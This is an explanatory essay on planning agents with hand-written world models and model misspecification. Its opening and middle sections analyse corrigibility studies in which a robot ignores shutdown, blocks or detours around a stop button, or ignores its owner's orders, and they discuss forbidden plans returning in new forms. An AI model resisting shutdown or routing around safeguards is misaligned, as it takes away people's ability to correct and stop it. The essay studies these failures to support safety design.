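σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot becomes certain, σ² goes to zero and only the negative term is left. Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then can't identify which actions are worth proposing.

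The incentive also disappears if the model treats the human as a source of random events. If a press comes with probability p whatever the value of U, waiting is worth 2(1 − p) in the example above, which is always less than the 2 from acting at once. The delivery robot's hand-written model makes this simplification by giving a press a probability of 0.1 regardless of what the robot is doing, so the robot can never infer from a press that something is wrong.

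*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines misspecification, where none of the models an agent can consider is true. In Carey's game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In 10% of games, a programmer's sign error makes the robot believe that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the robot takes the risky action regardless of what the human tells it. It therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no game yields more than 2, the average is negative whatever the human does.

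Adding a shutdown command to the game doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it for the same reason. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the command, the human can order the safe action, shut the robot down if it does something else, and get an average payoff of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach the risky outcome by a route where nobody can shut it down, it takes that route and the average payoff is negative again.

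Carey then tries changing the reward. A large reward for shutting down makes even correctly programmed robots shut down, so they do no work. A reward equal to what the robot would have earned by carrying on works if the detour leaves the robot worse off, but fails if the detour brings even a slight gain, for example because the robot can reuse the button's parts. The stop-button agent in the mailroom example had the same weakness. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes the related argument that no single reward can make an agent meet every standard for accepting correction. It proposes several separate rewards, with the safety rewards ranked first.

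Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that people have verified, rather than on all of the agent's beliefs about values. This supports hand-coding the stop mechanism, though the mechanism would still have to deal with detours.

A model can also be wrong about people because it leaves out something they care about. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders and then does what it thinks they would prefer. It scores each action as a weighted sum of the action's features and estimates the weights from the orders. With a correct model, this robot can do better than one that always obeys, because people sometimes give bad orders.

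Suppose the delivery robot scores routes only by travel time and battery use. Three routes take 1, 2 and 3 minutes and use 1, 2 and 3 units of charge, and the owner orders the middle one because the other two go past a meeting. No choice of weights makes the middle route the best, since the best is always the shortest or the longest. The robot can explain the order only as a mistake, so it ignores the order, even if the owner repeats it every day.

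In simulations with ten features that mattered to the person, robots whose models lacked some of these features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, and still outperformed a blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of too many features. They also describe a test for missing features. The robot obeys for an initial period and checks how often a first order is consistent with its model. If it often isn't, the robot keeps obeying.

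This is almost the opposite of the advice in the previous section, where leaving things out of the model made the robot safer. The two are consistent because the stop-button agent has no reason to resist, whereas Milli's robot can't understand why somebody might object. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent of this kind will shut down on request if, among other conditions, it knows what the human has observed. A person who presses the button because of the kneeling technician has observed something that the delivery robot's model can't represent, so the proof doesn't cover that press.

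### When a forbidden plan comes back in another form

Carey's detour around the button is a small example of a more general problem that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. If an agent's highest-scoring plan is bad and people add a penalty to exclude it, the next best plan may be a similar one that barely avoids the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the banned behaviour probably had a high score already, which is why the agent chose it.

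Yudkowsky's example is an AI system whose goal is to make people happy. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it turns to cocaine, then to a new drug that isn't on their list, and then to paying humans to administer the heroin. Each patch works until the system can think of more options.

The argument applies only if the agent searches for plans by their results, in a setting too complicated for people to list all the alternatives, and without an exact definition of what people value. In noughts and crosses, people can forbid the centre square and check that no other square does the same job, but in the real world there is usually another drug that can replace a forbidden one.

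For an agent that plans in a world model, these conditions depend on whether the forbidden result is still reachable and valuable inside the model. In the shift where disabling the button is worth 9 parcels and leaving it alone is worth 5.5, the engineers might subtract 100 points for using the lid. The planner would then park a trolley in front of the button for one step, which is also worth 9. Deleting the lid from the model gives the same result. The engineers would have to remove every means of blocking the button, which is feasible in a model with a dozen hand-written objects but not if a learning system keeps adding new ones.

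Cutting the link between a button press and the robot's later actions is different, because every way of blocking the button then takes an extra step and gains nothing. This is true of the lid, the trolley and any method the robot discovers later, so Yudkowsky's argument doesn't apply. It applies again as soon as blocking the button becomes valuable for another reason. For example, if a press also leads somebody to lock the mailroom, every method of blocking the button is attractive again, and forbidding them one at a time will work no better than before.

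Yudkowsky suggests limiting an AI system to approved categories of plans, rather than allowing any plan that nobody has thought to ban. A hand-written model does part of this, because the planner can use only the actions and effects that people have put in. But an approved action can still have effects that the model leaves out.

One commenter on the article objects that nobody sensible would build a system that maximises an explicit goal and then patch it with penalties, since such a design would fail for many other reasons. The objection has some force against the heroin example, but it is less reassuring for agents that plan with a hand-written model and an explicit reward function, because their design is quite close to the one the commenter considers hopeless.

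## Can an agent allow for errors in its own model?

A planner that treats one model as exactly right does not account for that model's errors. The simplest remedy is to give the planner several models and a probability for each.

Suppose the delivery robot often passes a doorway that people sometimes step out of. Passing slowly earns 6 points whatever happens. Passing fast earns 10 points if nobody steps out but loses 100 if somebody does. The engineers don't know how busy the doorway is, so they write two models. In the quiet model somebody steps out on 1% of passes, and in the busy model on 20%.

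| Action | Quiet model | Busy model | Average (equal weights) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8.9 | −12 | −1.55 | −12 |
| Slow | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each model, called the prior. After each pass, it multiplies each model's probability by the probability that model assigned to what happened, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The new probabilities are called the posterior, and the agent takes the action with the best average score under them.

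With equal weights on the models, the robot drives slowly. Each pass on which nobody appears multiplies the odds in favour of the quiet model by 0.99/0.8, or about 1.24. After nine of these passes the odds are 6.8 to 1, and the robot starts to drive fast. Driving fast is better at any rate below about 3.6%, so this is the right choice whether the true rate is 1% or 2%. Averaging can therefore deal with a misprediction as long as one of the models is nearly true.

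### When none of the models is true

Now suppose the doorway is empty all morning and busy at lunchtime. Both models assume a constant rate, so both are wrong. After 60 empty passes, the odds in favour of the quiet model are about 357,000 to 1. Each person who steps out divides those odds by 20, so four people have to step out in front of the robot before it slows down.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens to the posterior as data accumulate. If the model is correct, the posterior closes in on the true value of the unknown parameter. If the model is wrong, the posterior may be left with several values and never settle on any of them. Under suitable conditions, as Kleijn and van der Vaart showed in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006), it concentrates near the models with the smallest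 Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth,

D(g‖f) = Σ g(x) ln(g(x)/f(x)),

where g(x) is the true probability of an observation x and f(x) is the model's. This measures how much worse the model predicts the data, on average, than the truth would. The reward doesn't appear in the formula, so the closest model by this measure can still be a bad one to plan with.

The posterior can also put nearly all its probability on one model for no good reason. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018), Yang and Zhu consider a fair coin and two equally wrong models, one giving heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. The odds in favour of the second are 1.5 raised to the power of heads minus tails, so after 510 heads in 1,000 tosses they are about 3,300 to 1. One of the two models ends up with a probability above 99% in about 73% of experiments with 1,000 tosses, and in about 99% of experiments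 with a million.

If the first model gives heads a probability of 0.42, it is slightly less wrong than the other and eventually receives nearly all the posterior probability. But after 1,000 tosses, the worse model still has a posterior probability above 99% in 14.8% of experiments. A high posterior probability is therefore weak evidence that a model is accurate, unless there is another reason to think one of the candidates is true. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) reports similar overconfidence in prominent applications in macroeconomics and neuroscience.

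More data can make the predictions worse. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) fitted curves to simulated points. About half of the points were scattered around a flat line, and the rest lay exactly on it at a single spot. Every model wrongly assumed the same amount of scatter everywhere. The flat line was among the candidates, had a substantial prior probability and gave the best predictions. Yet as the sample grew, the posterior moved to increasingly complicated curves that predicted badly. Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to determine whether this happens with real-world data.

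Their remedy is to raise the probability each model gives the data to a power below 1, called the learning rate, so that each observation counts for less. In one example with 100 points, their method set the rate to about 0.4 and predicted well. At the doorway, a rate of 0.4 would make the robot slow down after three people instead of four. The gain is small because neither model includes any difference between lunchtime and the morning. Jewson (2026), who reviews such methods in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that collecting more data generally doesn't fix a wrong model either.

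### Planning for the worst case

Robust planning does without probabilities for the models. Given a set of models 𝓜, the planner chooses the policy π that achieves

max over π of ( min over M in 𝓜 of V(π, M) ),

where V(π, M) is the expected score of π if M is true. At the doorway, the worst case is −12 for driving fast and 6 for driving slowly, so the robot drives slowly. It continues to do so after a morning of empty passes, and is still driving slowly at lunchtime. The choice also guarantees 6 points if the rate lies anywhere between 1% and 20%, or changes from hour to hour. The price is 2.9 points per pass if the doorway is in fact always quiet.

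A robust planner can still learn from what it sees. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example that also applies to a robot choosing between two lifts, one of which is out of order. The robot has ten trips to make and doesn't know which lift works. If it always takes the same lift, it completes no trips in the worst case. If it picks a lift at random each time, it completes five on average. If it picks at random once and then uses whichever lift turned out to work, it completes 9.5 on average. The best policy here must depend on the result of the first trip, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

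Robust plans can be hard to compute. With an arbitrary set of models, even finding the worst-case score of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every large problem. Designers therefore often use "rectangular" sets, in which the worst case in each state is independent of the worst case in every other. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) warns that these sets can be very conservative. If the office staff are always in either the east wing or the west wing, a rectangular set still includes the case where they crowd both at once, and the robot may find no route worth taking.

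Engineers can derive the set from data. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) proves that if the learned ranges contain the true parameters with a given probability, the worst-case score is a lower limit on the true score with at least that probability. For example, if the stop button is pressed 103 times in 1,000 steps, the 95% interval for the chance of a press at each step is roughly 0.084 to 0.122. If the chance is 0.122, a robot that makes deliveries throughout its ten-step shift completes 6.0 on average, so its owner can be 95% confident of at least that average.

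The interval allows for error in estimating the number, but not for a difference between the system that supplied the data and the one in which the agent will work. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) calls this difference "nonstatistical error". If the log of presses comes from a different building, a longer log narrows the interval but doesn't reduce this error.

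### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author who writes as Diffractor proposed infra-Bayesianism, a way to combine Bayesian learning with worst-case planning, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. It is meant for agents whose hypotheses don't include the true environment. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that this is the normal situation in the physical world, because an exact description of the world would be far too complex for the agent to compute with.

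In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set, which is called Knightian uncertainty, and plans for the worst of them. Such a hypothesis can be true without being a full description. For example, the hypothesis that somebody steps out of the doorway on at most 20% of passes, in any pattern, may be exactly right even though it leaves out where people are going and why.

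The agent can hold many such hypotheses and learn which of them are true. Appel and Kosoy measure its success by its regret. Over T rounds, the regret against a true hypothesis is

T × (the best score per round that the hypothesis guarantees) − (the agent's expected total score).

Driving slowly guarantees 6 points per pass under the hypothesis "at most 20%", and driving fast guarantees 7.8 under "at most 2%". If both hypotheses are true, an agent with low regret against both must average close to 7.8 or better in the long run, so it can't keep driving slowly. For a task with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, Appel and Kosoy prove that regret over T episodes grows no faster than about H√(S³AT). The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, but their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

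Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a first working agent for very small problems in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In one test, the agent repeatedly chose between two levers. One lever gave 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the lever that gave points more often could also lose the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to the world being risky.

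When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that started with a 1% probability of risk had a median regret of 609.6 and a catastrophe rate of 65%. The infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6 and a catastrophe rate of 4%, the same as a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, but its median regret was 39.6, equivalent to pulling the worse lever 99 times in a safe world, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. In this experiment, caution protected the agent against a bad prior but increased its regret when most worlds were safe. The experiment doesn't test what happens when an agent's hypotheses leave out the true kind of world, because every agent's hypotheses included both kinds.

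### People as a set of possible behaviours

Sets are especially useful for describing people. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. The probabilities of the robot's own movements are fairly well known, but the people around it can be described only by a set of distributions, partly because they may react to the robot in ways that are hard to predict. If a model describes people by a set of allowed behaviours, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for legibility, the verifier has to show that the plan is safe for every behaviour in the set.

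For the delivery robot, the model might assume that a person can move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and takes one second to brake evenly to a halt. It covers 0.75 metres while braking, and a person walking towards it covers up to 2 metres. If it starts to brake whenever somebody comes within 2.75 metres, it will never touch a person while it is moving. An auditor can check this argument in a minute, and it doesn't depend on predicting where anybody is going.

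The drawback is that the robot can't pass anyone in a corridor 2 metres wide. The engineers could shrink the set, for example by assuming that people who are sitting down stay seated for the next second. This lets the robot do more work, but each added assumption may be false. The original set can also be wrong, since it doesn't include a child running at 4 metres per second.

### How long a guarantee lasts

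Even a good model will sometimes be wrong, and the chance of at least one error grows over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound for this. Suppose a verifier has proved that a policy meets its safety specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the probability that the model is right at every step, and the policy therefore safe, is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

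With ε = 0.001, the bound is 99% for a ten-step shift but only about 37% for 1,000 steps. To reach 99% over 1,000 steps, ε has to be about 0.00001. The bound is pessimistic because it counts every model error as a safety failure, and most errors are probably harmless. But it also rests on the optimistic assumption that the chance of an error is at most ε at each step *given that the model has been right so far*. If ε is only the overall error rate at each step, the errors might be spread out so that every run of 1,000 steps contains exactly one, and the guaranteed probability of safety would be zero.

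Testing is one possible source for ε. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The 95% upper limit on that rate is higher. After N independent trials with no failures, it is about 3/N, or three per million miles in this case. To establish an ε of 0.00001 with 95% confidence, the delivery robot would need about 300,000 steps without a model error.

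Such a record is also valid only while conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to sharing the road. A planner can also change the conditions through the plans it selects, and because of the optimizer's curse, the model is likely to do worse on those plans than it did in testing.

Engineers can also calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If two sensors each miss a person once in 1,000 times and their failures are independent, both miss the same person once in a million times. But if both are cameras, a dark corridor may make both fail at once, and the true rate may be much closer to one in 1,000.

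Another proposal, from the talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, is to base guarantees on Bayesian posteriors. The resulting estimate of ε would account for many theories at once, but it would have the same weakness as the coin example, where the posterior is nearly certain of a false model. None of these sources gives a reliable estimate for omissions, since even testing finds errors only in the quantities that somebody records.

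### Checking the model while the agent runs

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the running system for signs that its world model is inaccurate, so the agent doesn't have to rely on an error estimate made before it was deployed. At each step, the monitor compares the sensor readings with the model's predictions. If they differ by more than a set amount, the monitor transfers control from the planner to a backup system, which brings the machine into a safe state.

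At the doorway, the monitor might stop the robot from driving fast as soon as two people step out within ten passes. If the quiet model is true, this happens in only about 0.4% of ten-pass periods. At lunchtime, the robot would slow down after the second person, while the Bayesian agent waits for the fourth. The monitor reacts sooner because it tests only whether the quiet model still fits, without counting the 60 correct predictions from the morning in the model's favor.

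A monitor can catch some omissions as well. The delivery robot's model has no people in it, so it predicts that the corridor ahead is empty. If a depth sensor detects something 3 metres away, the prediction has failed, and the robot can stop without knowing that the object is a kneeling technician. But the omission has to affect something the robot measures, so a robot without a microphone cannot detect that its model leaves out noise. The warning also has to come early enough for the robot to stop, and it may hit the first person who steps out of the doorway.

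A stricter monitor raises more false alarms. If it has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, it will interrupt about 10% of ten-step shifts. Stopping may be dangerous too, as with the trolley on the ramp or a car on a motorway. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the backup system to have its own safety specification, less demanding than the main one, and its own world model, with fewer assumptions about the surroundings. A car's backup system might only have to pull over without hitting anything.

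They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This makes each proof easier, but it doesn't by itself make a long deployment safer. With ε = 0.001, each period of ten steps is 99% safe, but a hundred consecutive periods are only 37% safe. The renewals help if people use them to look for errors and correct the model.

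### Possibilities that no model contains

Planning for the worst model in a set still assumes that the truth is in the set. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, propose a more cautious rule for people who doubt this. It considers probability distributions outside the set too, but penalises them according to their distance from the nearest model in it. For a single model q, the value of an action is

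min over p of ( expected score under p + λ × D(p‖q) ),

where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence and a smaller λ means more caution.

Suppose the delivery robot has only the quiet model. With λ = 40, the value of driving fast falls from 8.9 to 4.5, below the 6 for driving slowly, so the robot slows down even though nobody has written a busy model. With λ = 100, the value of driving fast is 8.0, so the robot drives fast. The rule can protect against a misprediction nobody anticipated, but people have to choose λ, and the right choice depends on how wrong the model is.

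The rule doesn't protect against an omission. If the model says that nobody ever steps out, any distribution in which somebody does gets an infinite penalty, so the rule ignores that distribution. Using a set of models doesn't help if they all leave out people. None of them then includes a collision with the technician in the corridor, so averaging gives a collision no weight, and planning for the worst case in the set only guards against a late parcel.

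The engineers could add a catch-all model in which something unforeseen causes serious harm. If the harm is equally bad whatever the robot does, every action has the same worst case and the robot has no basis for choosing. If the robot is safe only while it waits, it never leaves the mailroom, and its owner has a strong reason to delete the catch-all. A useful catch-all has to treat some actions, such as moving fast or carrying heavy loads, as more dangerous than others in circumstances that nobody has described. The robot would then slow down near the technician, but it could still slowly push a light trolley across the cable the technician is repairing.

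## What happened when robots planned in hand-written models?

Engineers have built robots that plan in hand-written models since about 1970. The first, Shakey, already ran into things its model omitted or mispredicted. Shakey was a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute with a television camera, a range finder and bump sensors. It drove through a few specially built rooms and pushed large blocks. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) presented its planner, STRIPS, as a new way to apply theorem proving to problem solving.

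### How STRIPS finds a plan

STRIPS stores the state of the world as a list of facts, such as "the robot is at A" and "the box is at B". People write each action in three parts. The *preconditions* are the facts that must be true before the robot can take the action. The *delete list* contains the facts that stop being true after the action, and the *add list* contains the facts that become true.

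| Part | Push the box from X to Y |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | The robot is at X. The box is at X. |
| Delete list | The robot is at X. The box is at X. |
| Add list | The robot is at Y. The box is at Y. |

A second action, "go from X to Y", requires only that the robot is at X and changes only the robot's position.

Suppose the robot is at A, the box is at B, and the goal is to have the box at C. STRIPS first tries to prove the goal from the list of facts and fails. It then searches for an action whose add list would supply the missing fact, and finds "push the box from B to C". The box is already at B, but the robot isn't, so "the robot is at B" becomes a new goal. The action "go from A to B" supplies that fact, and its precondition is already true. The plan is to go from A to B and then push the box from B to C.

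In a retrospective on STRIPS, Fikes and Nilsson wrote that planning research focused on this kind of problem for many years and often borrowed the system's way of representing it. Many planners still use preconditions and effects.

### The frame problem and the qualification problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. In ordinary logic, the statement that a push moves the box to C doesn't imply that the door stays open or that the walls keep their colour. A programmer would have to write a separate statement for every fact that each action doesn't change. With 50 actions and 1,000 facts, that could require almost 50,000 statements. STRIPS avoids this by assuming that every fact stays true unless it is on the action's delete list.

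This assumption makes planning practical, but the model makes a false prediction whenever an action has an effect that nobody wrote down. Suppose a cup of coffee is standing on the box, and the model lists the cup's position as B. After the push, the model still lists the cup at B unless somebody wrote a rule that objects on a box move with it. If the model doesn't include the cup at all, it can't represent the coffee on the floor.

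McCarthy's qualification problem is that however many preconditions a model lists for an action, somebody can think of another. To cross a river in a rowing boat, for example, a person needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other, and the boat must not leak or be chained to the bank. If the list is short, the planner will predict that some actions will work when they won't, but if it is long, the robot may spend all day checking conditions before it moves.

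McCarthy's remedy, which he called circumscription, was a rule for concluding that nothing prevents an action unless the known facts imply an obstacle. If new facts imply one, the robot withdraws that conclusion. The robot can therefore plan with an incomplete list of possible obstacles, but it can't use the rule to discover an obstacle that its model can't represent.

Missing preconditions and missing effects tend to cause different kinds of failure. If the model omits a precondition, the action usually doesn't work, as when the box catches on a cable and stays where it is. Shakey had a second program, PLANEX, which compared the state of the world with the plan after each action and could call for a new plan. If the model omits an effect, the action works and the robot carries on. PLANEX would not have reacted to spilled coffee, because no later step depended on a dry floor.

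The exception is a precondition that people include to prevent harm. "Nobody is standing behind the box" is not necessary for a push to succeed, so a robot whose model leaves it out will get the box to C and may injure somebody on the way.

### Brooks's case against explicit models

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that researchers had been doing the hardest part of the work for their robots. He thought much of intelligence consists of picking out the few facts that matter from a complicated scene. Once a programmer has reduced a room to a list of boxes and positions, the robot only has to do a fairly simple search. Shakey's plans worked partly because researchers had built rooms plain enough for such a list to describe.

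Brooks proposed to "use the world as its own model", so that the robot keeps reading its sensors instead of maintaining a description that can become wrong. His robots had layers of simple controllers that linked sensors to motors. In an early robot, the lowest layer kept it away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. The lower layers kept working if a higher one failed. Another robot, Herbert, wandered around offices at MIT and collected empty drink cans.

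A delivery robot with an obstacle-avoiding layer would stop for a technician kneeling in the corridor even though nobody had programmed in any information about technicians. It would also have no reason to cover its stop button, because it never compares possible futures. For the same reason, it wouldn't hook a trolley to a safety line before a ramp unless somebody had built in a rule for ramps. Because the robot has no model, people also couldn't inspect one to find out what it will do next.

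Some tasks also need planning. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player moves one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Four disks take at least 15 moves, and several of those moves take a disk off the peg where it has to end up. A robot that only reacts to the current scene has no obvious way to find those moves.

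Later roboticists kept the explicit model but connected it to the robot's geometry. In *task and motion planning*, a symbolic planner chooses the order of the actions, and a motion planner looks for a grasp and a collision-free path for each one. Suppose a robot arm has to fetch a cup from behind a cereal box. The symbolic planner proposes "pick up the cup". The motion planner finds that every path hits the box, so the system adds to the model the fact that the box blocks the cup. The symbolic planner then plans to move the box first.

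Using a motion planner solves part of the qualification problem, because the planner computes from the objects' shapes what might block the arm. Engineers no longer have to list every possible obstruction, but they still have to write down any condition that isn't geometric, such as a requirement that the cup not be full of boiling water.

### Remote Agent

In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent control the Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Operators gave it goals for a period of time, and it worked out the commands. A planner-scheduler made the plan, an executive carried it out, and a program called Livingstone diagnosed faults. All three relied on hand-written declarative models, which describe how things behave without prescribing what to do in each situation.

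Livingstone's models gave each component several possible modes, such as "working" and "stuck", and described how the component behaves in each. Livingstone accepted a combination of modes as a possible diagnosis only if it was consistent with the sensor readings. Suppose the executive orders a camera to switch off, but a sensor still detects a current. Either the switch is stuck or the sensor is broken, and Livingstone would start from the more likely explanation and search for a repair or a workaround. Engineers didn't have to write a rule for every combination of faults, but Livingstone could consider only the failure modes they had described.

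Less than a day into the experiment, Remote Agent failed to order the engine to stop thrusting. NASA JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* attributes this to a timing error between two communicating parts of the program. In this kind of error, a process checks for a message, finds none, and goes to sleep until a signal wakes it. If the message arrives after the check but before the process is asleep, the process misses the signal and keeps waiting. The error caused a deadlock, in which parts of the program waited for each other indefinitely.

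The fault was therefore in the executive's code, not in the models of the spacecraft. Two years earlier, NASA researchers had used a model checker, a program that searches through the possible orders of events, to find an error of exactly the same form in the executive. After the flight, another team wrote a simplified version of the suspect code, and a model checker found the deadlock in that version too.

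The team decided it was safe to continue without changing the software. Remote Agent made a new plan and flew the spacecraft for six more hours. It also handled several simulated faults, including a thruster that appeared to be stuck, and met all the objectives of the experiment. During the deadlock, the engine had kept thrusting after the program stopped issuing commands. This did no damage in empty space with ground controllers watching, but it could be dangerous if a loaded trolley or a car kept moving after its planner stopped.

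### Symbolic planners against learned policies

Many current robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements without hand-written preconditions. Its main weakness has been handling unfamiliar conditions. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) tested four learned policies on cleaning a dish, putting a sponge in a pot, unzipping a bag and folding shorts. The table gives their average success rates.

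| Policy | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar positions | Unfamiliar positions and objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 72.3% | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| ACT | 48.3% | 17.8% | 5.5% |
| RDT-1B | 13.5% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| OpenVLA | 13.0% | 6.5% | 6.0% |

The test included no symbolic planner, and it would be hard to write a good symbolic model of a pair of shorts. Direct comparisons mostly use tasks that suit symbolic planners better, such as picking up, sorting and stacking rigid objects.

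On such tasks, planners have done well. *TiPToP* (2026) describes a system that recognises objects with pretrained networks and then applies task and motion planning. In 165 trials across 28 simulated and real scenes, it matched or beat π0.5-DROID, a learned policy, without robot training data. Its advantage was clearest in tasks with several steps or scenes with distracting objects. Because the system has separate parts, its developers could trace each failure to one of them, most often grasping.

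In a stacking task from *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (2025), a classical planner succeeded 86% of the time and an end-to-end neural network succeeded 58% of the time. The classical planner had an advantage because it received the true position of every object. But a symbolic planner that worked from uncertain perception, and gathered more information when it was unsure, reached 88%.

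Explicit structure seems to help most with long tasks. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025) reports that its learned baselines never solved the Tower of Hanoi, even after 500 full demonstrations. A planner with a symbolic model solved it reliably, but that model was learned from demonstrations, not written by hand.

The model may not need to be symbolic either. *Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026) describes a robot arm that learned a world model from its own play and used it to complete a real four-disk puzzle. This suggests that planning ahead matters more for such tasks than whether a person wrote the model. People who want a hand-written model for safety therefore can't count on it to keep outperforming learned ones.

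Engineers can also combine classical planning with a learned policy. *SkipVLA* (2026) replaces some of the policy's steps with classical planning. In three real pick-and-place tasks, with 20 trials each, this improved the success rate and speed of both policies tested. It also cut the onboard computer's energy use by 29.1% for one policy and 52.4% for the other.

The newest general-purpose models have weakened the performance case for planners. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a test by the data company Toloka of different ways to control a two-armed robot. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at the harder object-selection test when it controlled the movements directly, compared with 30% for a classical control stack. When Astra had to choose from a set of predefined movements instead, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at an easier test. This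 was one company's trial with a fixed set-up, and a classical control stack isn't necessarily a good symbolic planner. Still, hand-written actions clearly held a capable model back in this trial.

Progress is also so fast that comparisons from 2025 are out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. In August 2026, the leading policy could do a quarter of their tasks reliably, meaning in at least four out of five attempts. By November, the leader could do 43%. General language models now hold the top two places in the ranking, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

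### Two tests from November 2026

Google DeepMind announced a vision-language-action model in November 2026 that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls the company's most capable. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. One model tracked the workflow and another controlled the arms and hands. This resembles the division between task planning and motion planning, except that both parts are learned.

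The robot succeeded 96% of the time. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, notes that the company didn't disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the pace of the line. At one bracket a minute, a 4% failure rate would mean about 19 failures in an eight-hour shift. For safety, the number of failures matters much less than whether the robot leaves a bracket in the bin or hits a worker with its arm.

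The second test, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), gave language models control of a simulated humanoid. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, kept the notes and code it had written, and was then tested on ten new scenes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. It succeeded in every test episode with the toy piano, the abacus and the conveyor belt, but no model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

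These scores measure progress on the task, so they are weak evidence about harm. A few tasks do penalise side effects. For instance, watering the plants counts as a success only if the robot spills at most 20% of the water. Every model also walked to its goal without moving a package in all ten navigation episodes. That is encouraging, but ten episodes are too few to rule out, with 95% confidence, that a model knocks something over on a quarter of its walks.

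### Failures that stop the robot and failures that do harm

A robot that finds no plan and stays where it is fails at its task but usually hurts nobody. *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025) breaks down how planning robots fail. Its two-armed kitchen robot beat a vision-language model acting as the planner by an average margin of 17.5%. In some of the remaining failures, the robot left the food unsliced because the symbolic planner found no plan or the motion planner found no path without a collision.

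In other cases the system recognised an apple as a tomato, or made a valid plan for the wrong goal and put an object on a plate instead of a cutting board. The robot acts on these errors, and the hand-written rules don't prevent this because the plan satisfies all of them. Even in a legible model, the rules are only as reliable as the perception that supplies their facts. Confusing an apple with a tomato is harmless, but confusing a bag of flour with a bag of drain cleaner would be dangerous.

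Learned systems can do harm while completing the task. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the tests to provoke failures, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in a home.

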